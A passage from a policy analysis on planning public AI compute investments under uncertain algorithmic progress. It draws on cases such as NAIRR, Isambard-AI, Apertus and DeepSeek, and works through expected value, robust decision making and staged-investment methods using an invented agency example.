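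The United States has taken a more flexible approach with its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models that public agencies and companies provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, and in September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. But the programme still has no permanent legal status. A separate $100 million NSF programme will pay for coordination and training at up to ten regional hubs, while states, universities and companies pool the money for chips.

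Britain's AI Research Resource is built around publicly funded machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. In January 2025, the government planned to expand the resource's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

Switzerland has trained its own model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, with its parameters, code and data recipes open to anyone. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times as much as GPT-3.

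### A fixed machine over four years

Suppose a public body buys a machine that can train a model as large as any company's, a generous assumption, and keeps it for four years while the leading companies increase their training compute fivefold each year. Suppose also that everyone has the same methods and that better methods help equally at every scale. The table shows effective compute relative to the start.

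| After four years | Methods improve 2× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 16 | 10,000 |
| Leading companies | 10,000 | 6.25 million |
| Ratio between them | 625 | 625 |
| How far the machine is behind in time | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress greatly affects what the machine can do, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two sides, because both gain equally from better methods. The ratio depends only on the growth in chips, and a fivefold increase compounded four times is a factor of 625.

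The rate does change how many years the machine is behind. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the leading companies' effective compute grows by a factor of 5g each year, so they passed the machine's final level after 4 × ln g / ln(5g) years. The machine is fewer years behind when methods improve quickly, because methods then account for more of the companies' progress and the machine benefits from them too.

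Continued public investment keeps the gap smaller than it would otherwise be, but may not close it. A 20-fold expansion over five years, as in the British plan, means growing about 1.8 times a year. If the leading companies kept growing fivefold a year, their lead would still grow by a factor of about 156 over the same period.

Scale-dependent innovations widen the gap because the owner of a fixed machine can't move to the scale where such innovations help most. Suppose both sides adopt a new method whose advantage grows with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The companies, whose training runs are 625 times larger, would gain about 12 times as much from the method as the owner of the fixed machine would. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match each side's results, the ratio between them would rise from 625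 to about 7,500.

The ratio also grows if companies keep discoveries to themselves. If a company's methods improve threefold a year but only a twofold improvement spreads to everyone else, the company gains another factor of 1.5 each year, or about 5 over four years.

### Whether smaller developers catch up

A large gap in compute doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier argument that "meek models", trained on a fixed budget, eventually perform about as well as the largest ones, and shows that this depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, both kinds of model approach it and the gap shrinks to nothing. The gap can persist or grow forever on a measure with no maximum, and closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of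 the logarithm of compute, a quantity that rises by a fixed amount each time compute is squared.

The same difference between two models can look small on one measure and large on another. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If one developer uses 625 times as much training compute as another, its model's error rate would therefore be about 2.7 times lower. If the smaller developer's model gets a single step wrong 2 percent of the time, the larger developer's would get it wrong about 0.74 percent of the time. For sorting letters in a tax office, accuracies of 98 and 99.3 percent are almost equally good. On a job that requires 100 correct steps, the two models would succeed about 13 and 48 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

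So the case for a public model is strongest in tasks where a model can be good enough that a better one adds little. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and a stronger engine wouldn't change that result. The case is weakest where the best system wins everything, as in a cyberattack, where the attacker only has to get past the defender.

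Even on a bounded measure, the gap first widens. For loss, the formula of Fogelson and colleagues can be adapted to the fixed machine in the table:

gap in loss ∝ g^(−αt) − (5g)^(−αt)

Here t is time in years and α is the scaling-law exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer. With that value, the gap is widest after about 8 years if methods improve twofold a year, and after about 3.5 years if they improve tenfold a year. A public machine that lasts five years would therefore be replaced before the gap began to close in the slower case, but not in the faster one.

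The original argument is about a fixed budget, which is better than a fixed machine because it buys more computing every year. If chip performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, the peak in the slow case comes after 7 years instead of 8, which is still longer than most machines last.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their model may make catching up look easier than it is, because it assumes that everyone benefits from the same progress. They cite work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) on innovations that companies can keep to themselves, for example because they depend on private data or on one company's particular combination of models and hardware. The long-run result for bounded measures still holds as long as some progress is shared, but the long run could be very long, so the result is of little help to a public body deciding what to buy in 2027.

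The available measurements look more encouraging. In 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about four months. If progress is 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that lag is about 5 points, or roughly one doubling of the length of task a model can complete. The true lag may be longer, since developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to popular benchmarks.

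But this evidence is about companies that release their models openly, many of which are also buying more chips every year, so it doesn't show that a university with a fixed machine can stay four months behind. A public body can still usually download a model only a few months behind the best, without training anything, as long as those companies keep releasing their models.

### What governments concluded from DeepSeek

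In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The technical report for V3, R1's base model, gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed $2 an hour. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Governments also had to react to DeepSeek's efficiency claim.

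Governments drew different conclusions. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Members of Congress asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Within days, India's government said it would support a domestic language model and subsidise developers' access to more than 18,000 chips. Two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories.

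Plans to buy more chips followed a claim that AI needed fewer of them. The two can be consistent, because better methods make each chip more useful. But governments had already been planning much of this spending, and the same claim could support very different policies. If training is cheap, a small country can afford its own model. Restricting rivals' supply of chips may seem more urgent if they can do more with fewer, or it may seem less effective.

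DeepSeek's claim was much narrower than the reaction to it. The V3 report said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of buying the chips. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is true, some of the compute behind the result was OpenAI's.

The choice of comparison model matters too. By the 6 × N × D rule, counting only the parameters that process each token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used about 11 times as much for Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 300-fold in a year, which is implausible. Llama 3.1-405B was probably inefficient to begin with, as Rohin Shah argued about MIRI's estimate. DeepSeek had made real advances, but a government couldn't infer from one pair of models how fast methods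 were improving.

### What happens to each kind of commitment

Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for a particular purpose while the machine is still being built. Over an 18-month construction period, the compute needed to train a given model would fall about 3-fold if algorithmic efficiency improved 2-fold a year, and about 32-fold if it improved 10-fold a year. Users could still train a better model on the finished machine. But a government that justified the purchase by the need to train one specific model would have far more compute than it needed, while one that promised to match the leading companies would have far too little.

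The gigafactory tender deals carefully with changes in hardware. Bidders have to plan phase 1 in full but can be less specific about phase 2 because, as EuroHPC JU acknowledges, technology and its costs are changing rapidly. In phase 2, the price per unit of chip performance can't be higher than in the original bid. That protects public buyers from an increase, but not from overpaying if prices elsewhere fall. If chips keep delivering 30 percent more performance per dollar each year, the same computing would cost about 35 percent as much four years into the contract's service period as at the start.

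Counting in H100 equivalents makes different chips comparable. The larger uncertainty is how many chips a task will need after several years of better algorithms, which this count does not measure.

**Datasets.** Data can outlast several generations of chips and models, because researchers can reuse it with each new method. NSF is spending $83 million on systems for storing, sharing and using scientific data. One of these projects will last five years and cost $24.5 million, according to Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone*.

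How long a dataset keeps its value depends on how much it has been processed. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from newer data came largely from better selection and filtering, so a carefully filtered collection of web pages can go out of date, as software does. Original records, such as medical scans or court decisions, keep their value much better, because a project that has kept them can process them again when methods improve.

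**Trained models.** A model loses its technical value fastest, because its parameters can't benefit from later improvements in pre-training. Repeating the Apertus run on chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $9 million at $2 an hour. Two years later, training an equally capable model would cost about $2.2 million if algorithms became 2 times as efficient each year, and about $90,000 if they became 10 times as efficient each year. The $90,000 estimate is probably too low for a small training run if much of the progress depends on scale.

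Apertus could still be a good investment. A cheaper model with the same benchmark scores might lack documented training data or work less well in Switzerland's languages, and the team now knows how to train a large model. These benefits have to justify the cost, because a lead in performance won't last long enough to do so.

Skilled staff become more valuable when methods improve quickly, because they have more to adopt. If methods become twice as efficient each year, a team that adopts them a year late loses half of what its machine could do. If they become 10 times as efficient, it loses 90 percent. The data project led by the Morgridge Institute supports more than 15 full-time employees for five years, which is longer than most models stay useful. In the regional hubs, NSF pays for training and coordination and leaves its partners to buy the chips, which may go out of date sooner.

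Access to a model through a service is the easiest commitment to change. The gigafactories will offer ready-to-use models as well as raw computing, and EuroHPC JU can change the mix of the two in each contract after the first. If a better model appears, the operator can switch to it without replacing the building or the chips.

Who benefits from better algorithms depends on whether the buyer pays for chip time or for answers. In the gigafactory tender, bidders quote prices per chip-hour, even for ready-to-use models. If a new method lets each chip produce ten times as many answers per hour, public users get ten times as many for the same money. Under a contract with a fixed price per answer, the supplier would keep that saving until the next negotiation. A government that signs such a contract for five years could pay several times the market price by the end, even if the initial price was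 good.

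## How to plan a public AI project when the rate is uncertain

Planners in other fields have methods for committing money when an important rate is uncertain, and three of these methods suit AI projects. A project's planners can average a plan's results over several scenarios, look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly all of them, or spend in stages and keep the option to change course.

### An invented choice between three plans

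Suppose an agency has €100 million to spend over five years on a service that drafts official letters in several national languages. The agency and all its figures are invented. The service is worth €100 million for each year it runs, and the agency returns any money it doesn't spend. With today's methods, training a good enough model would take the full capacity of a €100 million machine. The agency can:

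- buy that machine now and have it working after a year;
- buy a quarter-size machine for €25 million, also working after a year, and decide at that point whether to spend the other €75 million on reaching full size a year later; or
- spend €20 million over the five years on renting a sixteenth of the full machine's capacity, available at once, to adapt open-weight models.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a plan with 1/s of the full capacity reaches the required standard after

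ln s / ln g years

or when its machine is installed, if that is later. With rented capacity (s = 16), that takes 4 years at 2 times a year, 1.2 years at 10 times and 0.7 years at 50 times, the range that Ho gives for current progress. The net benefit in millions of euros is 100 for each year of service, minus the cost. Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any plan achieves at the same rate.

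| Plan | 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large machine now | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 109 |
| Two stages | 275 | 375 | 375 | 342 | 34 |
| Rented capacity | 80 | 360 | 409 | 283 | 220 |

Each plan is best at one of the three rates. The agency never buys the second stage in these scenarios, because the small machine reaches the standard by year 2 even when progress is slow. The figures don't include any value from the large machine's spare capacity. With progress of 10 times a year, the large machine would match the two-stage plan only if other users got €75 million of value from that capacity.

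### Expected value

To calculate an expected value, a planner must list all the possible outcomes, measure their benefits in a common unit, give each outcome a probability, multiply each benefit by its probability and add up the results. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, describes estimating the probabilities as "often challenging and subjective".

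The averages in the table give the three rates equal probability. Other probabilities change the ranking.

| Probability of 2×, 10× and 50× | Large machine | Two stages | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | **300** | 295 | 138 |
| Equal | 300 | **342** | 283 |
| 5%, 35%, 60% | 300 | 370 | **375** |

A planner who trusts the small-scale experiments might choose the top row, and one who trusts the benchmark studies might choose the bottom row.

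HM Treasury recommends calculating switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would overturn the choice. The large machine beats the two-stage plan only if the probability of slow progress is above 75 percent. Renting beats the two-stage plan only if that probability is below about 15 percent, even if all the remaining probability goes to the fastest rate. These limits are more useful than the averages, because two people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it lies between 15 and 75 percent, and so both choose the two-stage plan.

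Averaging the rates instead of the results is a serious mistake. The mean of 2, 10 and 50 is about 21, and at 21 times a year renting has the highest net benefit, €388 million. But if the three rates are equally likely, renting has the lowest expected value of the three plans. A single average rate leaves out the slow case, in which the service doesn't start until year 4.

### Robust decision making

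Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for cases in which people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the analysis backward. Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. They work in a cycle of four steps:

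1. The people involved agree on goals, available choices and main uncertainties.
2. Analysts calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers weigh the cost of protecting the plan against those conditions, then revise it and repeat the cycle.

RAND tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were that high only when rainfall declined, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future. Analysts then tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set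 limit. That cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. These results come from RAND's own account of its method and describe simulations, not how the plan later performed.

The same approach works for the invented agency. Four rates of progress (1.1×, 2×, 10× and 50× a year), two delivery dates for the machines (on time or 18 months late) and two values for the service (€100 million or €60 million a year) combine into 16 futures. If the agency wants a net benefit of at least €100 million, the two-stage plan succeeds in 13 futures, the large machine in 12 and renting in 8.

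When each plan fails matters more than how often. Renting fails whenever algorithmic progress is 2x per year or slower. The large machine fails when it arrives late and the service is also worth less than expected. The two-stage plan fails only when progress almost stops and something else also goes wrong.

The agency can then fix a plan instead of rejecting it. For example, it could rent at first and buy the quarter-size machine after a year if progress is slow. If progress is 2 times a year, this change lets the service start in year 2 instead of year 4 and raises the net benefit from €80 million to €255 million. Renting is then about as good as the two-stage plan, with an average net benefit of €341 million and a largest regret of €45 million.

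Robust decision making avoids explicit probabilities but still depends on judgement about which futures to include and what counts as success. For example, if planners leave out the futures with a rate of 1.1, the two-stage plan succeeds in all 12 that remain and the large machine in 9. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the futures or the definition of success. The method also needs a model that describes the consequences of each plan reasonably well, and it can't find a robust plan if every available plan is fragile.

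### Staged investment and real options

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to expand, change or stop a project later. To value one, a planner:

1. identifies which decision can wait and what information will arrive before it;
2. works out the best choice for each thing the planner might learn;
3. weights those results by their probabilities; and
4. compares the total with the value of the same project without the option.

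In the invented example, the option to buy the second stage matters only if progress almost stops. If progress is only 1.1 times a year, the quarter-size machine alone wouldn't reach the standard within the five years, and the agency would lose its €25 million. With the second stage, the service would start in year 2 and the net benefit would be €200 million, so the option is worth €225 million in that case. If the probability of that is 10 percent, the agency could reasonably pay up to €22.5 million to keep the option open, for example by reserving floor space and electricity.

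Britain's next national supercomputer can be switched on in 2027 only because the University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection at the site, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). A new connection can take several years.

HM Treasury recommends real options analysis for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities used in it can introduce "spurious accuracy". For example, the option is worth €22.5 million if the probability of a near-stop is 10 percent, but only €4.5 million if it is 2 percent. The option is also worthless if the information arrives too late or if nobody is willing to act on it.

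UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds most of Britain's public research facilities, increasingly pays for projects in stages. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told the Public Accounts Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that UKRI may fund two or three years of detailed planning and then decide whether to go ahead. He accepted that the early money is lost if a project stops, but said the amounts are small.

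That schedule may suit a laboratory, but it is too slow for an AI project, because much of the detailed planning would be out of date after three years.

### When the aim is to match the frontier

All these results assume that the agency wants a fixed service. Suppose it instead wants to train its own models and stay less than a year behind the leading companies. Assume, as in the earlier fixed-machine calculation, that the large machine is as big as the companies' machines when the programme begins and that their training compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows for how many months each plan meets the aim if the agency buys the second stage.

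| Plan | 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large machine now | 5 | 17 | 29 | 17 |
| Two stages | 0 | 12 | 29 | 14 |
| Rented capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renting scores zero because the agency only adapts other developers' models. The large machine scores at least as high as the other plans at every rate, so its expected score is at least as high under any probabilities, and its largest regret is zero. Faster progress helps the large machine in this example, whereas it favoured the cheaper plans in the service example.

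Even under the best plan, €100 million buys only five months near the frontier if algorithmic progress is 2 times a year. An agency that doesn't need to train its own model would do better to rent one.

### State the aim as a capability

Planners should therefore decide what the project has to do before deciding how much compute to buy. A usable aim would be to "draft 90 percent of routine letters well enough to send, for under €1 each, by 2029". An aim to "operate 10,000 chips" is less useful because it doesn't show whether better methods have made half the chips unnecessary. HM Treasury requires objectives to be specific, measurable and time-limited, and doesn't accept an option that misses them as value for money. The EU's auditors have criticised its AI investment targets as outdated and vague, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*.

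This rule is harder to apply to a general research computer, because its users will want to do things nobody has thought of yet. The National Audit Office found that UKRI relies mainly on qualitative judgements of scientific merit because the benefits of new facilities are hard to estimate. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that benefit-cost ratios are not always adequate for decisions meant to transform the conditions they depend on.

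This uncertainty is a good reason not to demand a precise return from a research machine. Its owner can still specify the largest job a user should be able to run and how long users should have to wait, rather than defining the machine by its size. The owner should also revise those figures, because better methods will change which jobs are worth running.

### Tie reviews to measurements

A review works better when it compares a measurement with a limit that the project set in advance, as the water agency's did, because officials who just ask whether a project is "on track" rarely stop anything.

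The invented agency can plan without knowing the worldwide rate of algorithmic progress. It can train small models with current methods and estimate what multiple of its current compute it would need to meet its own standard. After a year, the quarter-size machine would need about 3.6 times its capacity if progress were 1.1 times a year, and twice its capacity if progress were 2 times a year. The second stage costs €75 million and gets the service running in year 2, so it is worth buying if the service would otherwise start more than nine months later. A nine-month delay corresponds to a remaining need of about 2.4 times the machine's capacity. Because the estimate is extrapolated from small models, the agency should run another test before buying if the result is close to 2.4.

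British auditors have documented the risk of approving a project without early tests. In 2021, UKRI approved an upgrade to a research aircraft before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies, relying on a business case that called the project "very low risk". UKRI had spent £46 million of the £49 million budget when it decided to retire the aircraft. Chapman told MPs that drones and ground-based instruments had improved in the meantime, which is a fair reason to stop. But the National Audit Office found that the upgrade was already late and would not have delivered all its planned benefits, so changing technology explains only part of the failure.

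Frequent reviews make hiring harder, because people won't leave secure jobs for a project that might end in six months. Long-term funding can partly solve this problem. Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre has at least £287 million for ten years, in a field that is also changing quickly. An AI project could similarly guarantee salaries for several years and review only the spending on chips.

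A programme also has to be able to spend money after redirecting it, as France's experience shows. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, finds that the government launched the second phase of its AI strategy without evaluating the first. The planners hadn't anticipated generative AI, so officials moved money to it after ChatGPT appeared. The auditors credit that change with early successes, including the emergence of about ten French developers. But most schemes started slowly, and by 30 June 2025 the programme had used only 35 percent of the money planned for 2023 to 2025.

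### Protect the spending that keeps its value

All three of the agency's plans need example letters, a test of whether drafts are good enough, and staff who can run that test, so spending on these is useful at every rate of progress. The test is especially valuable because without it the agency can't decide whether to expand, switch models or stop.

The same was true of the research aircraft. It will never fly again, but UKRI expects to reuse about 80 percent of the instruments developed for it, either on land or at sea.

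A government could take this rule too far and end up with skilled staff who have nothing to work on. The French state put Jean Zay, a supercomputer for AI research, into service in 2019, and the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, judged in 2023 that it met a real need. GENCI's *2025 année charnière* quotes that verdict. GENCI provides the machine and has an interest in quoting praise, but the auditors had also consulted researchers who use it. In 2025, the auditors found that France had neglected training, adoption by companies and use in public services. The country needed this less visible spending as well as the machine.

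### Set a limit on waiting

If the compute needed for a project falls tenfold a year, waiting another year will always look cheaper, so a planner who considers only cost would never start.

Waiting a year saves C × (1 − 1/g), where C is the cost of starting now, but it loses a year's benefit, V. Starting now is therefore better if

C < V / (1 − 1/g)

For a service worth €100 million a year, the agency should start once the cost is below €200 million if g is 2, €111 million if g is 10, and €102 million if g is 50. Even if progress were infinitely fast, the limit would be €100 million, so a project that pays for itself within a year should never wait for better algorithms. The formula assumes that the project ends on a fixed date whenever it starts, so delaying it by a year loses a year of benefit.

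Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER2, shows what a public project can lose through delay. It opened 18 months late, in November 2021, as the 22nd fastest computer in the world. The National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time. By March 2026 it had fallen to 88th. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 recommended a much more powerful successor, but the government cancelled one plan in 2024 because of concerns about short-term affordability. ARCHER2 is due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its replacement starts.

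Chapman disputes that researchers will be left without enough computing. He told MPs that from November, other machines will together provide more capacity than ARCHER2 does now. If so, Britain has filled the gap with several smaller systems, which is an argument for flexible capacity. But researchers still had to use an ageing machine for years.

### Price the cost of being locked in

Suppliers offer discounts for long commitments. Suppose a public body gets 30 percent off today's price per chip-hour by signing for five years. If chips deliver 30 percent more performance per dollar each year and market prices fall accordingly, the market price drops below the contract price after about 16 months. Over the whole contract, the body pays about a quarter more than it would have paid at market prices.

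A long contract may still be worthwhile if chips are scarce or the body can't risk losing access. HM Treasury's guidance includes the cost of cancelling a contract early in the expected cost of risk, and a planner who does the same can see how much the discount is worth.

Software written for one maker's chips creates another kind of lock-in. Emran Mian, the senior official at Britain's science department, told the Public Accounts Committee that a planned investment of over £1 billion in AI computing will buy a system that accepts different kinds of chips. He said the aim was to give British chip companies a customer, but the design could also make it easier to change suppliers. Supporting several kinds of chips takes extra engineering, so a small project may do better to rent computing than to build a mixed system.

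One risk of renting is that a department can easily renew an annual service without checking whether it is useful, even though the service is also easy to cancel. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said in a speech that departments used to make occasional capital purchases of software and now pay for services every year. He asked who was checking that AI licences produced the expected gains (*NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, Government Transformation, 2026).

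### Allow for political pressure

Ministers may prefer funding a supercomputer to funding a collection of test questions because they can open a supercomputer publicly. The National Audit Office warns that sponsors seeking funding have a reason to underestimate costs and to avoid splitting a project into phases. HM Treasury requires planners to correct for such optimism by raising estimated costs and timescales and lowering estimated benefits. For an AI project, planners should also test what happens if another organisation offers the same ability for much less before the machine opens.

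Sponsors have a reasonable argument for asking for everything at once, since the second stage may never come. The British government cancelled its plan in 2024 because of a budget problem, not because of evidence that researchers no longer needed the machine. If the invented agency lost its second stage in the same way, it could be left with a small machine that never meets the standard. A finance ministry can reduce this risk by setting the money aside at the start and publishing the conditions for releasing it.

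Outside scrutiny of the largest European projects will come after bidding has closed. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* schedules a special report on AI and high-performance computing for 2027, and bids for the large AI gigafactories close in December 2026.

### Indicators that should change the plan

The table gives possible triggers for the invented agency. The limit of 2.4 comes from the calculation above. The others are illustrations, and a real project would derive them from its own costs.

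| Measurement | Trigger | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to meet the standard, relative to what the project has | Above 2.4 times after a year | Buy the second stage |
| The same | 1 or less | Cancel the second stage |
| Outside price for an acceptable letter | Less than half the project's own running cost | Switch to the outside service |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | More than a year, or leading developers stop releasing them | Prepare to train models, perhaps with other countries |
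| Use of the machine | Below 60 percent for six months | Stop expanding and admit other users |
| Delivery of the machine | More than six months late | Rent capacity and reconsider the order |

The agency should take these measurements at least every six months, because the compute needed could be falling tenfold a year, which is more than threefold between reviews. It should test with its own letters and keep them private, so that developers can't train for the test. Someone who didn't propose the project should report the results, because the project's sponsors will usually find a reason to continue.
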